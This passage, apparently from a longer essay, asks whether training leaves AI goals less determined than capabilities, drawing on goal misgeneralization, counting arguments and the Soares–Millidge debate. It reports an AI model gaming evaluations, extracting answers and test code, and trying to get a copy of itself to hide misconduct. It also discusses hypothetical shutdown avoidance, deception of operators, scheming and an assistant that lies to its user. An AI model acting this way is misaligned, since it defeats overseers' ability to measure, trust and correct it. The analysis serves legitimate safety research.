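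Harding and Sharadin apply this to BERT's success on ordinary inference tests, which they consider a coincidence like Kevin's because simple heuristics largely explain it. Prompts, sampling methods and surrounding software usually count as test conditions, while the model itself is the architecture and weights, so fine-tuning produces a different model. If very little fine-tuning is enough to produce an ability, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model had it. Shah and colleagues instead define a capability as something the model can quickly be tuned to do.

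### What counts as a goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization with a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. The test compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces. One is that an agent was pursuing some reward $R$. The other is that a "device" was following some fixed policy $d$ that doesn't optimize anything:

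$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The values of $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each reward and each device, before anyone sees the behaviour. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward on the new inputs and the agent explanation is, on average, more probable than the device explanation.

Whether behaviour counts as goal-directed depends heavily on the priors. Suppose an agent in a corridor presses the right-hand key ten times in a row. If either end of the corridor is equally likely to be its goal, and a goal-directed agent presses the correct key 90 per cent of the time, the probability that such an agent produces these presses is about $0.5 \times 0.9^{10} = 0.17$. The probability that a device with a fixed sequence of presses produces them is $1/1024$, or about 0.001, if every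 sequence of ten is equally likely, so the behaviour counts as goal-directed. But if the device "always press right" has a prior probability of 0.2, the second probability is at least 0.2, and the same presses count as a habit.

A longer and more varied performance makes the device explanation less plausible. An agent that dodges monsters in levels it has never seen isn't repeating a fixed sequence, and a device that reacts correctly to every monster would be complicated. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probabilities of the agent and device explanations in a small grid world. For CoinRun, they proposed a likely objective and checked it against alternatives.

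Ngo and colleagues use a stricter criterion, by which a system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. The first condenses the agent's observations into an estimate of the current state, the second predicts how actions will change that state, and the third predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses the predicted rewards to choose among them. If the third part has learned to recognize desirable outcomes robustly, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

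Most networks that act have no part labelled this way. A single network could still learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights, but Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far existing networks do so.

### The same networks under different definitions

The definitions often disagree about the same network. The table applies four of them to networks from earlier experiments.

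| Network | Reliable success | Quick tuning | Trying | Planning towards outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier that favours texture | can't recognize repainted shapes | has part of the skill | isn't trying to name shapes | no goal |
| Bird classifier that relies on backgrounds | unreliable | has the skill but the wrong goal | arguably has the skill | no goal |
| Classifier that uses the digit and ignores the vehicle | can't recognize vehicles | lacks most of the skill | isn't trying to name vehicles | no goal |
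| CoinRun agent | can't reliably collect coins | unclear | isn't trying to collect coins | unknown |

The texture classifier can be described as lacking shape recognition or as competently pursuing texture. The amount of tuning it needs to use shape should decide between these descriptions, but the evidence falls between them. Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on painted photographs, which is slight tuning, raised its shape bias much less than retraining the whole network on a repainted ImageNet. The network evidently had some of the skill of recognizing shape before retraining, but not all of it.

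Shah and colleagues describe shortcut classifiers as pursuing the wrong goal. For example, they interpret a classifier trained on pictures that showed wolves only in snow as having the goal of detecting snow. They list the same capability, "image feature detection", for this classifier, the pneumonia network and two others, but nearly any working image network has that capability. To show that the wolf classifier had a goal failure by their own definition, they would need evidence that quick tuning could make it recognize wolves.

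The bird classifier comes much closer to meeting that condition, since a new last layer fixed most of its errors. It also did well without retraining when the birds appeared against plain grey. For Harding and Sharadin, this would show that it had the ability all along, if a plain background makes the test fair, as better lighting does for Kevin. Someone could object that recognizing a bird against distracting scenery is part of the task.

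We can use the quick-tuning definition to determine what a model can do, but not which of its training data gave it that ability. The bird classifier's skill seems to have come mostly from ImageNet, not from the bird pictures.

The CoinRun agent can also be described as bad at finding coins. It would still meet the formal test of Langosco and colleagues, under which an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it acts purposefully but earns little reward. Shah and colleagues added the requirement that the agent be capable of the intended task, so that an agent that can't pursue coins would count as a capability failure. The evidence on whether the CoinRun agent can pursue coins is mixed. Its estimates of future reward took little account of coins, but such an agent could apparently learn to collect moved coins with no further reward information.

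The way Langosco and colleagues counted failures doesn't settle whether capabilities and goals can be told apart either. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and a goal failure when it reached the end without the coin on levels where the coin had been moved. An agent that reached the end without the coin because it couldn't recognize one in an unfamiliar place would therefore have counted as having the wrong goal.

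### Three scores for a model that cheats

A model can also be good at something other than the task its evaluators set. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it.

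METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, so either of the others would put it far ahead. METR instead judged the model's overall level from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

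A small example shows why the figures can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the evaluators discard the six runs. If the model had been unable to cheat, its success rate could have been anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. Discarding the runs gives an accurate estimate of that rate only if the model would have done as well on those six tasks as on the other four. A model that cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it would have done worse on the six.

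The three calculations correspond to different ideas of capability. The first measures how reliably the model does the task as METR set it. The last measures how reliably it gets a passing grade by any means. The middle one resembles the procedure Harding and Sharadin recommend, in which evaluators discard outputs that weren't attempts at the task and calculate the success rate on the rest. They warn that the result becomes less reliable when few attempts are left. Here, discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of its interval is nearly 900 times the lower end.

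METR thinks that the evaluation prompt and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. Evaluators could rewrite the instructions and repeat the same tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol then solved them without cheating, the earlier cheating would be a goal failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, because changing the prompt counts as quick tuning. If it stopped cheating and failed, the earlier cheating would have hidden a lack of skill. If it kept cheating, evaluators would still not know whether the cause was a goal failure or a lack of skill.

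### Two scores for the same model

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, came from different harnesses and different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize published results for both harnesses at every effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (per cent) | Harness that preserves reasoning (per cent) |
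|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

At the same effort setting, results under the two harnesses differ by 36 to 81 points. The effort setting matters a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the other, so the effect of more reasoning depends on how the model's memory works.

OpenAI, which has an interest in higher scores, argues that benchmark results also depend on the settings and prompts that evaluators choose. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning as part of the conversation. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. In a sense, the harness tested the model out of distribution, because the model had been trained with its earlier reasoning available.

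According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardized set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons between models fair. Comparing scores across the two set-ups is certainly unfair. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8, both on the Standard harness.

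Harding and Sharadin would probably treat the harness as a test condition and conclude from the higher score that Astra can play these games, since on their view a model has to succeed under only one suitable set of conditions. They make an exception for very elaborate software, which they think creates a new system. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built search algorithms and planners for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

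Astra had a skill that its score under the Standard harness didn't fully reflect, but nothing suggests that it was competently pursuing a goal other than winning. It was short of memory, or perhaps not good enough at deciding what to write down. ARC Prize considers that ability a fair thing to test, and believes that a future system with general intelligence should succeed with notes alone. A hidden skill therefore amounts to a goal failure only when the behaviour also fits some other aim, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol went looking for the answers to its tests.

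### The dilemma

If the bird classifier's mistakes count as capability failures, they are good evidence that training data underdetermine capabilities. The data fitted both a rule about birds and a rule about backgrounds, and the network became unreliable at recognizing birds. On that reading, Soares and Yudkowsky would be wrong to treat competence as something that training reliably corrects, at least in systems like this.

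But a defender of their view can reply that slight tuning was enough to reveal the skill. The network's mistakes would then count as goal failures, and so as further evidence that training data underdetermines goals rather than capabilities. The same reply applies to any shortcut network that someone repairs with slight tuning.

The reply has a cost, because the definitions of Shah and colleagues make part of the asymmetry true automatically. Let $K_m$ be the set of tasks that a model performs well on new inputs after at most $m$ units of tuning. Its capabilities are the tasks in $K_m$ for some small $m$, and its consistent goals are the tasks in $K_0$. Every task that a model performs well without tuning is also one that it performs well with a little tuning or none, so

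$$K_0 \subseteq K_m$$

If $X$ is the intended task, it follows that, over any collection of training runs,

$$\Pr(X \in K_0) \le \Pr(X \in K_m)$$

Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, training can therefore never produce the intended goal more often than it produces the matching capability, whatever the data or network. A larger allowance $m$ reclassifies more capability failures as goal failures without any change to the networks. The definitions were designed to identify a kind of failure, and they do that reasonably well. They are unsuitable for showing that goals are less determined than capabilities, because they allow tuning when testing for a capability but not when testing for a goal.

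The comparison still fails if we allow the same amount of tuning for both, because $K_m$ would then define both goals and capabilities. Under these definitions, the only difference between having a skill and having the corresponding goal is the tuning.

Some shortcuts count as capability failures even under the generous definition. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer barely helped the network tell cars from trucks, and the transformer trained on planetary orbits did not arrive at Newton's law after further training. In these cases, the data left open whether the network would learn the skill, not just whether it would use it. They are therefore better evidence than the bird classifier that training data underdetermines capabilities.

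Treating the bird classifier's reliance on backgrounds as a goal also does little to support the argument about dangerous goals, because that "goal" was easy to replace. If goals in general were like that, training data would underdetermine them, but they would be easy to correct.

### What the distinction predicts

The distinction is most useful when it helps developers choose a remedy. A network that has the skill but doesn't use it needs a small correction, whereas one that never learned the skill needs different training data, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle experiment.

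For more capable systems, the relevant question is whether more knowledge would fix the failure. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranges Alice's social life and learned to book restaurants before the COVID-19 pandemic. If it doesn't know about the pandemic, telling it should fix the problem. But if its goal is to get Alice into restaurants, it may know that she would prefer a video call and book a table anyway. In their invented dialogue, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and knowing Alice better would only make it more persuasive.

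Some proposed safeguards work only if a system has information that its behaviour is not what people want. Shah and colleagues suggest that researchers might find that information inside the system, or use a second copy of the system to expose it. Neither method would help with an assistant that had no information about the pandemic.

The two kinds of failure can also do different amounts of harm. Shah and colleagues' partner-following agent merely got stuck when its view was upside down. When its partner always chose a wrong target, the agent navigated skilfully but kept incurring penalties, and it did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that incompetent systems cause accidents, but a system that capably pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states.

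The distinction between capabilities and goals fits planning agents best. In PlaNet, a developer could keep the part that predicts what actions will do, replace the part that predicts reward, and get an agent that uses the same knowledge for a different purpose. This separation is a physical fact about the agent and doesn't depend on how anyone describes its behaviour.

### Where the distinction breaks down

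Even in a planner, the boundary between capabilities and goals is not entirely clean. Suppose PlaNet is meant to collect coins but ignores one of an unfamiliar colour. The part that predicts reward may give the coin a low score because it learned to score gold-coloured things highly, which looks like a wrong goal. Or the part that summarizes observations may have failed to register the coin, so that it was never scored, which looks like a failure of perception. The agent ignores the coin in both cases. A reward predictor that has learned to score coins highly must also have learned to recognize them, so it contains a capability as well as a goal.

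The game-playing program AlphaZero raises a similar problem. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that it learned human chess concepts such as king safety, which they take as a sign that a network can learn robust representations of outcomes. If AlphaZero overrated king safety and lost games as a result, one could say that it had learned a slightly wrong goal or that it was slightly bad at chess, and these descriptions are equivalent for a program whose purpose is to win.

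Capabilities and goals are even harder to tell apart in systems without separate parts. Langosco and colleagues think that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction, in which capabilities correspond roughly to an understanding of how the environment works and goals to the reward. Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, and they acknowledge that the distinction is difficult to draw there. They mention adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Researchers disagree about whether these expose defects in a network or real regularities that people don't notice.

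Behaviour alone can't always separate capabilities from goals in agents either, as Armstrong and Mindermann's driver showed. Harding and Sharadin concede that behavioural evidence also underdetermines what a model is trying to do, and that researchers may have to look inside it. They also discuss a hypothetical model that training has made so reluctant to produce hate speech that no prompt could get it to. One might say that this model could still produce hate speech if it tried, or that it has lost the ability. They suggest an amendment that makes an ability depend on what the model is actually likely to do, so that a strong enough aversion removes it.

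Capabilities and goals are still worth distinguishing in systems that plan, and in any system where a small intervention redirects a skill without damaging it. For a narrow classifier, reporting how much tuning the network needed is more informative than deciding whether to call its mistake a wrong goal. The hardest cases are systems capable enough to disguise one kind of failure as the other. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was still visible, but warned that a future model with a much cleaner record might only have become better at avoiding detection. A drop in detected cheating could therefore reflect a better goal or more skill at hiding it, and METR considers it impossible to check which without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

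## Arguments that the difference is one of kind, and the replies

Some failures, such as the bird classifier's, fit neither "lack of skill" nor "wrong aim" very well, but clear cases of the two could still differ in kind. Writers who think they do mostly rely on four claims:

- Experience corrects false beliefs but not unintended aims.
- Almost any training improves general competence.
- Capable agents repair their own mistakes but not their own aims.
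- There is essentially one route to general competence, and it leaves the target open.

A difference in kind requires something that can fix capabilities but could never fix goals.

### Beliefs that fail and aims that don't

Yudkowsky's remark that reality hits back relies on the idea that events can show that a belief is false but can't show that an aim is wrong, because an aim contains no prediction.

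Training on results should remove false beliefs but leave unintended aims alone, because a result can prove a belief wrong but not an aim. For example, an engineer who expects a bridge to stand is wrong if it falls, but a saboteur who wants it to fall isn't wrong about anything if it stands.

The usual reply is that developers also train on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. If a model has an unwanted aim that shows in its answers, those answers get low ratings, and training changes the model's weights just as it would after a false prediction.

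Defenders of the argument object that ratings are not the same as what developers want. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, training favours flattery. More speculatively, a model with human-like empathy might spend part of its reasoning, while solving millions of calculus problems, on whether this is a good use of its time. It would then score worse than a model with an odder aim that never got distracted. In both examples the intended aim scores worse in training than its rival, so, like the surgical ink, they are not cases of underdetermination.

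But training compares a model's outputs with records, not directly with the world, and the records may be wrong or incomplete. A language model trained on text containing a popular misconception gets a lower loss by repeating it than by correcting it. Flawed data can therefore teach false beliefs as well as bad aims.

Capabilities and goals do differ in how easily developers can get better evidence about them. Many independent sources can show whether a type of bridge is safe, but evidence about what people want comes only from people. What they say they want, what they choose, what makes them happy and what they endorse in hindsight often conflict, and a designer can check each of these measures only against the others. This may make goals much harder to specify, but it is a difference of degree.

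If there were no fact about what people want, training would have no intended aim to miss. If there is such a fact, a system that learns to predict people will tend to learn it along with other facts. The argument therefore has to rest on the difference between knowing what people want and wanting it too. Learning to predict people doesn't by itself make a system want what they want, but training on their preferences might. So the argument shows a difference in kind between two sources of feedback, but not a limit on what training as a whole can do.

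### Training that teaches something anyway

Training environments contain bugs, wrong labels and loopholes that their designers don't know about, yet they still produce generally capable models. If a developer means to train a model on weather records but accidentally uses the Spanish Wikipedia, the model won't be able to recite the weather, but it will know more than it did before. A model that learns to cheat an automatic grader may even become a better programmer in the process. General competence lowers the loss on almost any task, so flawed training can still produce it, whereas an intended aim lowers the loss only where designers have set up training so that it does, and mistakes in that setup can produce a different aim.

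Imprecise training should work when the flaws in different tasks are unrelated, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each of $n$ tasks moves a network one unit towards competence and ten units in some unwanted direction. If the unwanted directions are unrelated, the unwanted movements partly cancel and typically total about $10\sqrt{n}$ units. After 10,000 tasks, the network has moved 10,000 units towards competence and only about 1,000 in unwanted directions. If every task has the same flaw, nothing cancels, and the unwanted movement is 100,000 units.

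Flaws in human feedback are probably often shared, because most people like flattery and miss the same subtle mistakes. This is a good reason to expect trouble with goals. But spurious cues can be shared too, as when most photographs of water birds show water. Developers can also make the flaws in feedback less alike, for example by combining raters with different expertise. In this respect, goals and capabilities differ only in degree.

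The argument also compares a broad success with a narrow one.

| | Many outcomes count as success | Only one outcome counts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | becoming more competent in general | recognizing pneumonia from the lungs |
| Goal | having some fairly stable aim | having the aim that the designers intended |

Imprecise training often achieves the outcomes in the middle column but often misses those in the right column. Brown and Young's agents, for example, developed fairly coherent preferences. But the model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia failed to learn the particular skill its developer wanted, so the example doesn't show that training data determine particular skills.

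Soares can accept all this, because he worries about systems that are generally competent but have the wrong aim. Such a system could be dangerous even if it lacked many of the specific skills its developers wanted. That competence is a broad target therefore supports his forecast better than it supports the claim that capabilities are well determined.

### A logarithm that starts with 2

The argument from self-correction concerns what a system does with the flaws left by training. Its defenders imagine a model that has learned, from a coincidence in its training data, that logarithms nearly always start with 2. This could happen if most of the examples involved three-digit numbers, whose base-10 logarithms all start with 2. The model has also learned a sound general method, which it needs for the other digits.

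Suppose the model is later designing a suspension bridge and needs the logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.699.

1. Out of habit, it writes 2.699.
2. Something then goes wrong. Raising 10 to the power of 2.699 gives 500 instead of 5,000, or the simulated bridge collapses in a storm.
3. The model is trying to design a bridge that stands, so it looks for the cause and traces it to the logarithm.
4. It calculates the logarithm again and ignores its habit.

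The model has corrected its answer without help from its trainers. Now suppose the trainers wanted a model to be nice, but their ratings sometimes rewarded it for making people dependent on it, and it learned to value both. It may notice that it values dependence, but whether it treats this as a fault depends on its other values. It might give up encouraging dependence, give up being nice, or merge the two into a new trait. It can't learn from a failed calculation which of these its trainers would have wanted.

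People seem to show the same contrast. A pupil whose heart races during a maths test tries to calm down, because the adrenaline that helped her ancestors escape predators now gets in her way. But people who use contraception rarely feel obliged to stop merely because natural selection favoured reproduction.

A little notation makes the reason clear. Let $V_g(\pi)$ be how well a policy $\pi$ does by the standards of goal $g$, and let $\pi_g$ be the best policy for that goal. Then for every other goal $g'$,

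$$V_g(\pi_g) \ge V_g(\pi_{g'})$$

An agent that pursues a goal $g$ as well as possible gains nothing, judged by $g$, from starting to act on a different goal $g'$, unless somebody rewards the change itself. But more accurate beliefs usually help an agent whatever its goal.

The inequality also gives an agent a reason to resist correction by others. Soares imagines a company that trains a system to let itself be shut down in video games and is pleased with the results. When the system becomes far more capable, it starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where that helps. But an agent with the intended goal would have the same reason to keep it, so self-correction leaves in place whatever goal training produced, good or bad.

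### Where self-correction fails

The bridge designer could correct itself because it had feedback, the ability to see that something was wrong, and an aim that the error got in the way of. Many of the systems that learned shortcuts lack at least one of these.

| System | Has an aim that the error frustrates | Gets feedback while in use | Can see the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model designing a bridge | yes | yes | yes |
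| Pneumonia classifier at a new hospital | no | no | no |
| Transformer predicting orbits | no | no | no |
| Agent that finishes a game level without understanding it | yes | yes | not yet |

The pneumonia classifier gets no feedback after it labels an X-ray. Doctors may discover its mistakes and retrain it, but then people are supplying the correction, as they have to for goals. The orbit model predicted the planets' positions accurately, so even feedback would have given little sign that it lacked Newton's law. The game-playing agent has an aim and gets feedback, but because it succeeds at earlier levels, the gap in its understanding doesn't show until a later one.

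Even the bridge designer has corrected only one answer. Its weights stay the same, so the habit may return the next day unless it keeps a note or somebody trains it further. It also needed a reliable way to check its work. If it had checked the logarithm by the same faulty habit, it would have got 2.699 again and carried on.

Self-correction therefore does little to support the claim that ordinary training data determine capabilities. But it does give a reason to expect shortcuts to matter less in agents that can test their work, at least for errors that hinder what those agents are trying to do.

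An assistant can correct errors in what it pursues if its main aim is to do what Alice wants. A mistake about her wishes is then a false belief, which her reactions can correct. But the trainers first have to give the assistant that aim and make it outweigh the others. Correcting beliefs has a requirement too, because a badly confused agent can't find its own errors. That requirement is easier to meet, since nearly any aim gives an agent a reason to improve its beliefs, but only a few give it a reason to adopt the aims its designers intended.

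Of the four claims, this one comes closest to establishing a difference in kind. Greater intelligence doesn't give an agent the missing reason to correct its goals. But the difference is in what agents correct on their own. While developers can still train a system, they can use new data to change its goals as well as its capabilities. The argument therefore shows that errors in goals may last, but not that training data can't prevent them.

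### One route, with its target left free

Soares expects very different kinds of training to lead to the same competence because the principles of good reasoning are simple, like the laws of arithmetic. What humans want has no such simple basis, so the system's goal remains undetermined. In terms of description length, a short program could specify general intelligence, but specifying the intended goal would take a longer one.

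It is doubtful that trained networks converge on one way of reasoning, since some language models do arithmetic with many partial rules. The claim about the target faces a separate objection. A model trained to predict human writing has already learned a great deal about what people want, so its developers may only need to connect its behaviour to a concept it already has.

The objection suggests that specifying a goal takes little information. If a model has a million concepts, about 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to choose one, provided that each rules out half of those remaining ($2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million). OpenAI spent millions of dollars training GPT-3 but only thousands fine-tuning it to summarize text. However, the answers have to distinguish the right concept from similar ones. "What people want" and "what people approve of when they see it" may agree on a million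 training examples, which would then not show which one the model has adopted. Developers need examples on which the candidate concepts differ, just as they need examples that separate a skill from a shortcut. If they can get them, the difference between specifying a goal and teaching a skill is one of degree.

The word "free" also has two senses here. It can mean only that competence does not determine the target, or it can mean that developers can set the target as well. In PlaNet, for example, a developer can replace the reward predictor and keep everything else. The more cleanly the target separates from the competence, the smaller the part of the system that developers have to get right. Soares's pessimism therefore needs a further premise, such as his expectation that a highly capable system will resist having its target changed.

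In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) doubt that training will produce a separate "goal slot". They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully replaceable goal is inefficient because the system has to retain information that is useless for its current goal but might matter for another. Networks that learn one task end to end generally do better than networks assembled from reusable modules.

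They also argue that a component can look like a goal without working like one. They imagine a hospital planning system that gets $N$ plans from a language model, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. As $N$ grows, they expect the system to find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training would give such plans the lowest estimates. This is a reasonable argument against inferring an agent's aims from one component, although a hospital that never operates would still be a bad outcome.

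Soares also relies on an analogy with human evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, considers it a poor guide to AI training. (A "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the moment when a system's abilities start to work far outside its training.) Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but all of that learning is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the traits of the next generation. AI training, by contrast, adjusts the network itself at every step and keeps the result. Developers can also choose examples in advance, whereas natural selection couldn't expose early humans to contraception and favour those who refused it. The analogy still shows that competence can outgrow the process that produced it, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when developers can plan that process ahead of time.

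### Whether judging is easier than doing

Millidge takes the opposite view to Soares in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His starting point is a conjecture in a paper on RLHF that reward models usually generalize better than the models they train. He offers several reasons why this might hold widely:

- Reward models are often small additions to a large network, sometimes a single layer, and they work well without much training effort.
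- A judge that is unsure about an outcome can safely assume that it is bad, but an agent that is unsure how to reach an outcome still has to find a way.
- Checking a proof is easier than finding one.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.
- People discuss their values constantly, so a model that learns from text will pick those values up.

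His view explains how preferences can extend beyond abilities, which Soares's contrast leaves out. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one. If a system acquired that preference, the preference would already cover abilities the system gained later.

But most of his reasons concern the ability to recognize good outcomes, which is itself a capability. A reward model can be small because it uses features the large network has already learned, as a new last layer did in the bird classifier. That is good evidence for the pointer argument, but a system can judge outcomes well without caring about them. Soares expected language models to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and says this ability is little evidence about how hard alignment is.

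The comparison with proofs works best where the rules for checking are exact. Someone buying an air conditioner may be unable to tell which of two models cools better, even though comparing them should be much easier than building one. Caution under uncertainty helps only if the judge detects its own uncertainty, and a reward model that had learned a shortcut could assign high confidence to a wrong judgment.

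Millidge himself warns that a reward model may have flaws that a system finds if it optimizes directly for high scores. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets the highest possible score. A system that considers ten plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a plan, and one that considers 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance. A reward model that is reliable enough for a weak planner may therefore be too unreliable for a strong one, so better planning can undo the advantage that Millidge describes. He also says that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in systems that act partly from learned habits instead of explicit planning.

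If he is right, goals are easier to determine than capabilities in at least some respects. His reasons all concern how much training or information each requires, so this would reverse Soares's asymmetry but still be a difference of degree.

### Counting the goals that fit

Another argument that training leaves goals undetermined relies on counting them. Joe Carlsmith discusses it in a report on scheming, which is when an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue others later. On this argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce one.

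Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network has to learn a fairly specific function to answer new questions correctly, while one that only memorizes its training examples can do anything on new ones. There are therefore "more" memorizing networks, so training should produce one of those, and neural networks should never generalize.

They illustrate it with an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained 992 problems. The number of functions that answer all 992 correctly is

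$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}$$

A function chosen at random from these would be right on about one new problem in 20,000. But the trained networks did generalize to new problems. The count also suggests that wider networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more bad functions, but they usually generalize better.

Limited capacity doesn't explain why networks generalize either, because they can also represent solutions that fail on new data. Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples and obtained some that were nearly perfect on the training set but no better than chance on new data. These "poisoned" networks had weights quite close to those of an ordinarily trained network that scored 98.5 per cent.

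Belrose and Pope conclude that both counts misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour one. The results depend on how one divides the possibilities. If the possible outcomes of rolling a die are its six faces, the principle gives each face a probability of one sixth, but if they are that the die lands balanced on a corner or that it doesn't, the principle gives the corner a probability of one half.

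### Replies to the parody

One reply is that it was reasonable to expect networks to overfit until experiments showed otherwise, and that researchers had to find training methods that worked. Nobody has comparable evidence about the goals of systems much more capable than people. This reply is fair, but it justifies uncertainty about those goals, not confidence that they will be wrong. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

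A more technical reply is that one should count programs instead of functions. Among all long strings of bits, the share that begins with a particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$, so simple rules take up far more of the space than complicated ones. Suppose 20 data points lie on a straight line, and recording the height of each takes 8 bits. Describing the line takes 16 bits, while memorizing the heights takes 160. A memorizing rule also needs, say, $m$ bits to specify what it does elsewhere. There are $2^m$ such rules, and their total share is

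$$2^m \times 2^{-(160+m)} = 2^{-160}$$

The number of memorizing rules makes no difference, because each rule's share shrinks as the number grows. The line has a share of $2^{-16}$, which is $2^{144}$ times larger than theirs. If we count programs, we should therefore expect a learner to find the line, so the parody no longer works.

The same calculation could still favor an unintended goal. If "get high scores" takes 10 bits to describe and the intended goal takes 20, the unintended goal has 1,024 times the share. But nobody knows the real lengths, and they depend on the description language. Belrose and Pope object that intuitions about simplicity can't settle which goals are likely, and Belrose also sees little reason to expect reasoning about abstract computers to carry over to neural networks. In any case, the calculation applies to skills too. If location takes 10 bits to describe and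 shape takes 20, a star-and-moon classifier should learn location. Counting programs may show that a simple rival will beat the intended rule, but not that goals and capabilities differ in kind.

Someone could instead follow the philosopher Michael Huemer and apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is explanatorily fundamental. If an agent's goal causes its behaviour, one could then count goals but not behaviours, and the parallel with memorizing would fail. Belrose and Pope reply that goals are convenient summaries of behaviour, not causes of it. Belrose later explained that this reply is a fallback, because the counting argument already fails for anyone who rejects the principle of indifference.

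Belrose and Pope illustrate their view of goals with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots do equally well where most small black dots are flies. Fodor thought natural selection could not settle which of the two a frog was aiming at. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no such precise inner aim, and that a selection process only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the system is likely to meet.

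That answer removes the puzzle about inner aims, but a developer still needs to know what the system will do in unlikely situations. The two descriptions of the frog, for example, imply different behaviour if somebody throws it a black pellet. If goals are patterns of behaviour, they are underdetermined in the same way as skills, which counts against a difference in kind.

### What the parity argument leaves open

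The parody shows that networks don't learn arbitrary rules, but it is weaker evidence that they learn the intended one. The new addition problems came from the same range as the training problems, so success on them is mostly an in-distribution result that a shortcut could also achieve. Belrose and Pope say that networks generalize imperfectly, and cite work by John Miller and colleagues in which performance in training predicted performance on quite different test sets. But such a correlation can hold across many models even if they all make the same mistake.

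Belrose and Pope also say that deep learning must be strongly biased towards the generalizations people want, or it wouldn't be economically useful. But developers choose data and methods partly by trial and error and can discard networks that fail. The networks they keep may be useful because of this selection as well as a helpful bias.

The CoinRun results support the parity argument for goals in particular. Agents missed far fewer coins when the coin was moved in just 2 per cent of the training levels, even though an astronomical number of strange goals still fitted the data. The cheese maze results suggest the argument has limits, since agents kept going to the corner after seeing many counterexamples. For both skills and goals, the outcome depends on which simple rules compete and whether the data distinguish them.

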